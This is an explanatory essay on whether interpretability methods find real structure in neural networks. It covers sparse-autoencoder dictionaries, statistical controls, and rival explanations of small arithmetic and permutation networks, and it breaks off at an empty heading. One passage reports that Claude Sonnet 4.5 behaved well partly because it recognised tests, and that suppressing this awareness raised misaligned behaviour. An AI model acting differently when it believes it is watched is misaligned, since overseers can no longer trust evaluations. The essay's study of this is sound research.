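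Heap and colleagues also explain why the sparse structure survives. If an activation is a mixture *x = Dz* of a few active features *z*, a random layer that multiplies it by *W* produces *(WD)z*, a mixture of the same few features along different directions. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small simulations random networks with ReLU preserved this structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

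Heap and colleagues did distinguish the networks by measuring instead how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, and some entries responded to many different words while still matching their descriptions. In randomised models most entries remained tied to one word or a few. They therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that dictionaries have captured what trained models have learned, not that dictionaries miss it. They tested only one family of language models. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that dictionaries extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

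### The same data, a different starting point

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, so two runs can end differently even with identical data. To measure how much, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion words and word fragments in the same order. An algorithm then paired the entries of the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions both produced it, with a cosine of at least 0.7. That allows an angle of about 45 degrees, which is still close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular.

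Only 42 percent of the dictionary entries were shared between runs. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35 percent of the entries in one run's dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Two runs on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, shared 30 percent.

Many of the unshared entries were rare, and they were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second dictionary might have concluded that the model had no feature for the abbreviations.

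The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of entries. If models had a fixed list of features, we might expect larger dictionaries to converge on it. Longer training raised the overlap, and autoencoders with the strength penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries with the penalty, found more than 90 percent of entries in common. The instability therefore depends partly on how researchers build the autoencoder.

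Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each entry was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable entries accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones contributed little and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. Although their individual directions changed from run to run, together they occupied much the same region of activation space, so they were not simply noise. Two surveyors can likewise map the same field with differently oriented axes, and nothing in the field determines which axes are right.

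Gerasimov and colleagues combined distinct entries from several runs into dictionaries that were more stable and explained as much variation as before. Combining runs makes the result depend less on chance in any single run, but it doesn't show that the chosen axes belong to the model. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that a dictionary can function well without having reproducible features.

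### Taking Einstein apart

A dictionary's entries also depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries find a set of units that is unique, complete and indivisible. They compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

They tested completeness by inserting entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An entry that reduced the reconstruction error supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that increased the error duplicated information already there. They found both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but the larger ones also used part of their extra capacity to represent information the smaller ones already covered.

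To test whether the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary were indivisible, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of those entries. It split an entry for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This doesn't show that these parts are more fundamental than the Einstein entry, because the researchers also chose the size of the second dictionary.

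The numerical example shows how such compounds can arise. Suppose the entry (1, 0) stands for blue, (0, 1) for square and (0.6, 0.8) for blue square. Representing a blue square takes a total strength of 7 with the two separate entries (3 for blue and 4 for square), but only 5 with the compound entry. The penalty is therefore lower with the compound, even if the model represents colour and shape separately. For three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary needs six entries, one for each colour and each shape, while a large one can have nine, one for each combination, and activate only one at a time.

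A specific entry can also keep a general one from activating. Paulo and Belrose cite work by Chanin and colleagues in which an entry for words beginning with L may stay inactive for "lion" because a separate entry for "lion" is active instead. Someone using the general entry to detect words beginning with L would then miss "lion", even though the entry's label is accurate for nearly everything that activates it.

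Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results are strong evidence that enlarging a dictionary won't find such units, but a different method might.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. A scan measures so many places that the signal in some will match the timing of the photographs by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

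*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the dead salmon as an analogy for analyses that find an explanation in a system known to have no relevant mechanism. Its example is a version of BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights. On 300 film-review sentences, the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this from them to some extent. A standard correction for the number of comparisons would remove the correlations. It would not help with results like those of Heap and colleagues, where scores are far above chance but no higher than a random network's.

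*The Dead Salmons* separates four kinds of error, and sparse autoencoders are open to all of them.

| Error | Form it takes in sparse autoencoders | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is unstable | Entries change with the random starting point | Repeat the training and report how often each entry returns |
| The measurement doesn't match the claim | A good label score counts as evidence of something learned | Compare with randomised networks |
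| Several explanations fit equally well | Different axes describe the same region | Ask questions on which the explanations differ, or report them all |
| Even the best explanation fits badly | Part of every activation remains unexplained | Allow other kinds of explanation |

Controls can largely deal with the first two but mainly just diagnose the other two. For example, repeated training can show that several sets of axes fit, but it can't select one.

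The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first state which questions *q* the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure mistakes. The error of an explanation *e* is then an average over the questions:

*L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)*

*D* measures the difference between two answers. If the lowest achievable *L* is still high, no explanation of the permitted kind fits. If several explanations share the lowest value, the researcher should report all of them. Questions about interventions can sometimes break the tie, because two dictionaries that reconstruct the same activations may predict different effects from switching an entry off. Exact ties can still occur, and researchers have studied them in networks small enough to examine completely.

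*The Dead Salmons* recommends using an ordinary significance test to compare a trained network with randomised ones. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if training made no difference. With *B* randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so a trained network that scores higher than all of 20 randomised ones has a p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05. Different controls rule out different explanations. A fully random network shows what the model's architecture and the text can produce without training, while a half-trained copy shows what was already present midway through training.

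The paper describes many of these controls as needing little compute, which is true for a probe. For a sparse autoencoder, each randomised network needs a newly trained dictionary, so using 20 randomised versions of a large model takes considerable compute. The paper also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. An unstable dictionary entry can still lead a researcher to a real mechanism if other tests then confirm it.

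*The Dead Salmons* argues that many of the field's improvements so far, such as controlled probes and random baselines, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its answer to the possible objection that the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. The paper largely agrees with another objection, that usefulness is the best test of an explanation, but points out that a test of usefulness also needs a control.

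### Google DeepMind changes course

Around the start of December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which it adopted usefulness as its standard. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would now choose problems for their importance to AI safety, try the simplest methods first and measure progress on concrete tasks. Its reasons included disappointment with its own work on dictionary learning and changes in the behaviour of AI models, which gave it more interesting problems to study.

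The team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders at a given level of sparsity. It succeeded, but didn't know what the improvement meant because nobody could say how small the error had to be. Concrete tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few dictionary entries would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was largely false. Dictionaries also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

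In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) also drew on an episode at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. Researchers computed a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionaries did not improve on it.

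These comparisons are better evidence of how useful dictionaries are than of whether their entries correspond to real features. A probe learns from labelled examples of the exact property a researcher wants to detect, whereas a dictionary has to cover everything in the activations without labels, so it could contain real features and still perform worse. Google DeepMind accepts that dictionaries are good at finding things nobody was looking for. For example, they have helped to uncover a model's hidden goal and representations of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. The team reduced its work on dictionaries because it thought they didn't justify the field's level of investment.

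One reader of the forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that asking for a foreseeable benefit steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. The team itself says more ambitious work might succeed with enough time.

Defenders of dictionaries have also challenged some of the negative evidence. *AxBench* (2025) had found that even simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a chosen concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) repeated the comparison with a different way of labelling the dictionary entries, and the dictionaries then matched the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of additional training that takes little compute. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from poor labels, an evidence limit that better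 labelling removed. The new result concerns steering, so it doesn't address the failures on unfamiliar data or unlearning. *Steering LLMs?* itself says that dictionaries are not the cure-all that people once took them for.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Google DeepMind also criticises dictionaries for leaving a significant reconstruction error that "shows no signs of going away". Gao and colleagues had found that the error falls as dictionaries grow but levels off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what this remaining error consists of.

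"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" studied the errors of existing sparse autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For about 247,000 activations, it subtracted the autoencoder's reconstruction from the original, which left an error vector. It then used 150,000 of the cases to fit a linear formula that predicts the error vector from the original activation, and tested the formula on the rest. The formula typically predicted about half of the variation in the error vectors (15 to 72 percent, depending on the autoencoder), which it could not have done if the errors were random. Another linear formula predicted the size of the error even better.

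The predictable half of the error suggests that dictionaries miss whole directions in activation space. It shrinks as dictionaries grow, so some of it probably consists of ordinary features that don't yet have an entry. Engels and colleagues call the other half nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes with the same number of active entries.

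Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on each part separately. The dictionary for the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well, and its entries were harder to interpret. The nonlinear part still affects the model's predictions. When they removed either part from the activations, the predictions got worse roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

Searching for the best feature strengths on each input, without relying on the encoder, reduced the nonlinear error very slightly. Adding information from the dictionaries of earlier layers reduced it more. At least some of the remainder therefore comes from the usual practice of analysing one layer in isolation, and a better method can recover it.

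The rest has several possible explanations. Some components may be active on almost every input, and sparse dictionaries are badly suited to those. Some features may not be single directions. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a dictionary of directions can only approximate with many separate entries. Part of the remainder may also represent properties for which people have no concept.

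The size of the remainder doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because researchers calculate it by subtraction. It includes everything that a short sum of directions fails to capture, whether familiar or strange. The remainder's persistence is good evidence that such sums describe activations incompletely, and that insufficient training is not the only cause. But this is a fault in an assumption about mathematical form, and people can replace it with another assumption they already understand. To show a limit in human concepts, researchers would have to isolate a stable component of the remainder, demonstrate that the model uses it, and find that people's best descriptions still fail to predict when it is active. Engels and colleagues did not attempt this, and they defined the components they did isolate only by whether a linear formula predicts them.

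## Small networks that add numbers: rival explanations settled by better tests

Researchers cannot run a language model on every possible input, so they can test an explanation of it only on a sample. Some therefore study small networks that learn a single mathematical task. These networks have so few possible inputs that they can check an explanation against all of them. Even so, researchers have published conflicting explanations of the same networks, and they needed better tests to choose between them.

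The best-known task is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours: after 112 the count returns to 0, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different positions in the input, which here hold the two numbers. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed improvement called grokking. A memorised list of answers would not help with new pairs, so the network must have learned some method of adding.

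### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network arranges the numbers around circles and adds their angles. The method is easier to follow with modulus 7, where the numbers 0 to 6 sit 51.4 degrees apart. This puts 3 at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1. These angles add up to 411.4 degrees, a full turn plus 51.4, which is the position of 1. This is correct, because 3 + 5 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

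The network stores each number's position as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and combines them through two identities from school trigonometry:

*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)*

*sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)*

Here *w* is the angle between one number and the next. The coordinates of 3 are (−0.90, 0.43) and those of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97). The identities combine these into (0.62, 0.78), the coordinates of 1. The last layer then scores each candidate answer *c* as *cos(w(a + b − c))*, which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

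On one circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, so the network adds up the scores from several circles. The circles differ in how many places apart they put successive numbers. This spacing, *k*, is the circle's frequency, and *w* is *k* times 360/7 degrees. The scores for 3 + 5 are as follows.

| Candidate answer | One circle (*k* = 1) | Two circles (*k* = 1, 2) | Three circles (*k* = 1, 2, 3) |
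|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than the next best. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

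A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except the five reduced its error by 70 percent. The explanation also helped account for grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the circle mechanism formed gradually, well before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The jump came when the training procedure, which favours small weights, removed the memorised answers.

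### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with modulus 59. They call the method of adding angles the Clock. It requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, which an attention layer can do. When they held the attention weights constant, the network still arranged the numbers in circles and answered correctly, but it used another algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

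The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at an angle of 205.7 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 411.4 degrees, which is again the position of 1. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only needs to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, like finding which slice of a pizza holds an olive. Instead of multiplication, this takes absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

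The two algorithms give slightly different scores:

*Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))*

*Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))*

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on the difference between the two numbers. Both scores peak at the right answer, so the algorithms can be distinguished by the size of the peak but not by accuracy alone. Four pairs that all add up to 1 modulo 7 illustrate this for a single circle.

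| Pair | Clock's score for 1 | Pizza's score for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers being added. They divided the score's variation among pairs with the same difference by its variation among all pairs. A result near 0 means that the difference largely determines the score, as in the Pizza algorithm. The result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for an ordinary one.

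Another test measured how the output responds to tiny changes in each number's coordinates. The Pizza uses only the average of the two numbers' coordinates, so the same change to either number has the same effect. The responses to the two numbers had a similarity of 99 percent in the network with constant attention and 33 percent in the ordinary one.

For single circles isolated in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the outputs, and the Clock formula for 75 percent. If nobody had written down the Pizza formula, researchers might have taken the 75 percent as decent support for the Clock, the wrong algorithm for this network.

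The Pizza works poorly for two numbers on nearly opposite sides of a circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where the lines meet and are hard to tell apart. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. Its accuracy was 33 percent with one circle, 91 percent with three and 100 percent with all six.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between constant and normal. Networks with weak attention learned the Pizza, and those with strong attention learned the Clock. The switch was fairly sharp and occurred at a higher attention strength in wider networks. So two networks can learn the same task from the same data in different ways, and a correct explanation of one may be wrong for the other.

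Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers in these experiments, and 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones, met the strict standard for a circular arrangement. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claimed that a single abstract algorithm covers the various circuits researchers had found. This need not contradict the earlier result, because the Clock and the Pizza can count as two algorithms or as two versions of one, depending on how much detail the description includes.

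### A dispute about shuffling five cards

Another dispute concerned networks that combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of items. Five cards, for example, have 120 possible permutations, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single one of those 120. The network receives two permutations and has to identify the combined one, which, unlike a sum, can depend on the order.

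Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks by generalising the circle algorithm. Each number modulo 7 corresponds to a rotation, which a small table of numbers called a matrix can describe. Multiplying the matrices of two rotations gives the matrix of the combined rotation. Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, supplies such matrices for shuffles and many other operations.

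Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network looks up a matrix for each shuffle, multiplies the two, and multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer. It then takes the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. If the candidate is right, undoing it puts every card back where it started, and the trace is at its largest. For rotations, the trace is twice the Clock's score.

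For the main type of matrix in the five-card networks, the trace is the number of cards the candidate puts in the right place, minus 1. The right answer therefore scores 4, and a candidate with two cards in the right place scores 1. This score and a second one, for whether the shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, together accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the outputs.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. Of the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, 24 leave card 1 in its place, another 24 move it to place 2, and so on. These five sets of shuffles are examples of cosets. Stander and colleagues found that nearly every neuron responds almost identically to all the shuffles in a coset.

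In their main example, a neuron helps to determine whether card 1 ends up in place 5. If the first shuffle moves the card to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, it contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's sum. If the second shuffle moves the card in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to place 5, it contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 1 to place 2, contributing 2. If the second moves the card in place 2 to place 5, it contributes −2, so the sum is 0 and card 1 ends up in place 5. If the second instead moves the card in place 4 to place 5, it contributes 2, so the sum is 4 and card 1 ends up somewhere else. ReLU turns negative sums into 0, so a second neuron with all the signs reversed detects those. With 25 such tests, one for each card and place, the network can identify the combined shuffle.

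This method requires no matrix multiplication but predicts the same pattern of outputs. A candidate's score depends on how many cosets it shares with the right answer, which here is the number of cards it puts in the right place. That number is the trace plus 1, so the 85 percent supports both explanations equally.

Stander and colleagues looked inside the network for evidence of matrix multiplication and found none, apart from the simple case of even and odd shuffles. They also intervened in 128 networks, where reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both signs left it unchanged. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a single neuron detect both positive and negative sums, reduced the error. The coset explanation predicts all these results.

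Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the coset explanation could not fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. So although the interventions could have shown that the coset explanation was wrong, the original results were only weak evidence for it.

### The corners of a tetrahedron

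Wu and colleagues found a structure that the earlier researchers had missed and that combines their explanations. The structure is easiest to picture with four cards. A tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces) has four corners, and every shuffle of four cards matches a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners in the same way. A matrix describes each movement, as representation theory requires. The movements that take a given corner to the same place form a coset. With five cards, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

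In the network, each neuron corresponds to a pair of corners, *p* and *q*. Up to scale, a candidate's score is a sum over all such pairs:

*score = −Σ (p · Mq) × ReLU(d · (p − q))*

The dot stands for the dot product, *d* is a fixed direction, and *M* is the matrix of the shuffle that remains after undoing the two input shuffles in the candidate answer. If the answer is right, *M* leaves every corner where it is. The product *p · Mq* is largest when *M* moves *q* exactly onto *p*. For the right answer, this happens only when *p* and *q* are the same corner, which makes the ReLU term zero, so the network subtracts no penalty. For a wrong answer, *M* moves some corners onto others, and the network subtracts a penalty whenever the new corner lies further along *d* than the old one.

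This also explained why Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one type of four-by-four matrix much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues calculated that the more common type needs at least five corners, and so 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten corners and 100 neurons.

### Why a short proof is evidence of understanding

Wu and colleagues needed a stricter test than interventions, and they took one from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which uses an explanation of a network to prove that it answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. The explanation is valuable if it leads to a proof that is much shorter than running the network on every input but still guarantees nearly the true accuracy. Both conditions are necessary, because running every input proves the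 exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network, and proving that the accuracy is at least 0 percent takes no time but is useless.

For example, suppose someone claims that a network adds modulo 7 with three circles. An ideal network of this kind gives the right answer a lead of 3.5 for every pair, so checking one pair covers all 49. The prover must then work out how far the real network can depart from the ideal one. If the prover can show from the weights that no score is off by more than 1, the right answer still leads by at least 1.5 and the proof is complete. If scores can be off by 2, the lead might disappear, so the proof would not guarantee that the network's answers are right.

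A wrong explanation can make the guarantee weaker or the proof longer, but it cannot make the guarantee false, because the proof must allow for every difference between the explanation and the real weights. A short proof with a tight bound therefore shows that the explanation captured a real regularity in the weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Interventions offer no comparable measure of simplicity.

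Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. These networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Running every input took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.9 percent. A proof that used part of the explanation took about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95 percent accuracy. One that relied on more of the explanation took about 2 million but guaranteed only 70 percent, because the explanation did not match the weights perfectly.

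Wu and colleagues applied the test to 100 perfectly accurate five-card networks. Proofs based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0 percent accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from Chughtai and colleagues' explanation either, which did not cover how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. Proofs based on the corners took a third as long as running the network on every pair. They guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but 0 percent for about half.

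They then inspected the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the corner explanation, for instance by leaving out some pairs of corners. The average guarantee was 92 percent among the 55 networks without any of the departures they had identified. The failed proofs led them to networks they did not yet understand, and they claim to understand only about half of the 100.

A weak guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation. The coset explanation includes correct observations about the neurons, yet it yielded a guarantee of zero. The guarantee also depends on how someone translates the informal explanation into a proof, and a better translation might have produced a higher one.

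### How language models add

The circle method also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. But that model, too, learned only this task, whereas a language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, with the same weights it uses for everything else.

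In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and found that the models represent numbers on a kind of helix. It combines a component that grows steadily with the number and circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Interventions supported the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark also proposed that the models add with a version of the Clock, but they could not isolate the calculation that combines the two numbers' helices, so the evidence for the Clock is weaker.

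Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the approximate size of the answer. Another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

These findings may be compatible. A circle that repeats every ten numbers is a natural way to represent the last digit, and a component that grows with the number can represent its approximate size. But the studies examined different models with different methods. Lindsey and colleagues also used a learned dictionary of features, so some of the uncertainty about such dictionaries applies to their account.

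The measurements from small networks should be much easier to extend to language models than the proofs. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, so a researcher can test a language model on all of them and check whether the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers, as it does in the Pizza algorithm. But Gross and colleagues found that a proof must assume the worst about every unexplained part of a network, and that these worst cases compound from one component to the next even when the actual errors are small. A large language model has far more components, most of them unexplained.

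### The mathematics already existed

Better tests settled much of the disagreement about these small networks because the rival explanations predicted different measurements, which is not true of every pair of explanations. The obstacle was therefore mainly a limit of evidence. New ideas also helped, since nobody had described the Pizza before Zhong and colleagues, and the corner explanation was new too.

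But the researchers built these ideas from nineteenth-century mathematics they already knew, namely the analysis of waves, cosets and representation theory. They also chose the tasks partly because the mathematics was well understood. Nanda and colleagues could recognise a cosine in the activations because they knew what a cosine was. We can therefore learn little from their success about what happens when a network relies on a regularity that no mathematician has described. It is not yet clear whether the networks without circles, or the five-card networks for which the proofs failed, contain such a regularity.

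## Networks small enough to examine completely, where several explanations still fit

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues asked whether a network's behaviour always has only one explanation that passes the tests interpretability researchers normally use. They trained very small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are each 0 or 1. Two inputs have only four combinations, so anyone can run the network on all of them. The networks were also small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation.

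An explanation of this kind names an algorithm and the part of the network that carries it out. Some researchers first search for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own, then work out what its parts compute. Others start with a candidate algorithm, search for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps, and use interventions to check the match. Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies, and neither led to a unique answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that several different circuits, interpretations of circuits, and matches between algorithm and network can pass the field's current tests at the same time.

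### One circuit, two readings

A network with two neurons is enough to show how a single circuit can have two interpretations. For inputs *a* and *b*, it computes:

*h1 = max(0, a + b)*

*h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)*

*output = h1 − 2 × h2*

| *a* | *b* | *h1* | *h2* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function known as XOR. Both neurons are necessary, because without *h2* the last row would give 2, and without *h1* no row would give 1.

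Someone thinking in terms of logic will say that *h1* detects whether at least one input is 1, *h2* detects whether both are, and the output means "either but not both". Someone thinking in terms of arithmetic will say that *h1* counts the ones, *h2* is the carry, and the output is the count minus twice the carry, which leaves the last digit of the sum in binary. For example, 1 + 1 is written 10 in binary, with a carry of 1 and a last digit of 0. Both readings give the right output in all four rows.

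A little algebra turns one reading into the other. Let *or* be 1 when at least one input is 1, and let *and* be 1 when both are. The count always equals *or + and*, and the carry equals *and*, so the count minus twice the carry is *(or + and) − 2 × and*, which is *or − and*. The two readings are therefore equivalent as accounts of what the whole circuit computes.

The two readings differ on *h1*, however. In the logical reading, its values of 1 and 2 both mean "yes", while in the arithmetical reading the difference between them matters. We can test this by setting both inputs to 1 and replacing *h1*'s value of 2 with the 1 it has when only one input is 1. The logical reading predicts that the output will stay at 0, because "at least one" is still true. The arithmetical reading predicts 1 − 2, or −1, which is what the network produces. A defender of the logical reading could reply that *h1*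 represents *or + and*, but that sum always equals the number of inputs set to 1, which is the arithmetical reading.

Now suppose that a final step turns any output above 0.5 into "yes" and everything else into "no", and that we can see only this answer. Neuron *h1* can be 0, 1 or 2, and *h2* can be 0 or 1, which gives six combinations, three of which never occur in normal use. The raw outputs are 0, 1 and 2 when *h2* is 0, and −2, −1 and 0 when *h2* is 1. Both readings predict "yes" for the same two combinations and "no" for the other four, so swapping activations between runs can no longer distinguish the two readings.

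Whether the readings are rivals therefore depends on what we need to explain. If we only need to explain how the circuit reaches its yes-or-no answer, choosing between them is a matter of taste. But if another part of the network also uses *h1*, a researcher who has labelled it "at least one" may not see why that part reacts differently to 1 and 2. The idea of a carry is a new concept that adds a rival explanation without eliminating the old one.

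### Sixteen circuits that do the same job

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which the circuit itself is ambiguous. The network has two inputs, *x1* and *x2*, and six components.

| Component | What it computes |
|---|---|
| *v1* | *x2* |
| *v2* and *v3* | *x1*, twice |
| *v4* and *v5* | Whether *x1* and *x2* differ, twice |
| *v6* | Always 0 |

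The network outputs 1 when an odd number of components are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals *x2*.

Six components have 64 possible subsets, 16 of which give the right output for every input. Five of those 16 contain no smaller working circuit. One is *v1* alone, which copies *x2*. The other four each combine *v2* or *v3* with *v4* or *v5*, and work out *x2* from *x1* and whether the two inputs differ. So there are two algorithms, and the second fits four different circuits.

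An obvious reply is to make the tests stricter, and interpretability researchers commonly prefer smaller circuits. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards for "small".

| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | *v1*, *v2*, *v3* |
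| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | *v2*, *v4* |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | *v1* |

Only *v1* meets the last standard, so the strictest test selects a single circuit. But if the network had three copies of *v1*, its output would be the same and all three would meet the standard equally well. The smallest circuit can also be a poor guide to the full network. Switching off *v2* in the full network makes it output whether the inputs differ instead of *x2*, which someone who believed *v1* was the whole explanation would not expect.

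Researchers usually check whether a circuit matches the network by comparing the two on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues also applied a stricter test to several image models, using software to prove that a circuit matches for every possible image within a small distance of the sample images. Circuits that other methods had selected from samples often failed after tiny changes to the images. The proofs therefore rule out circuits that match the sample by luck, a problem that better evidence can remove. They don't settle the choice between *v1* and the pair *v2* and *v4*, because both match the network exactly.

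### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

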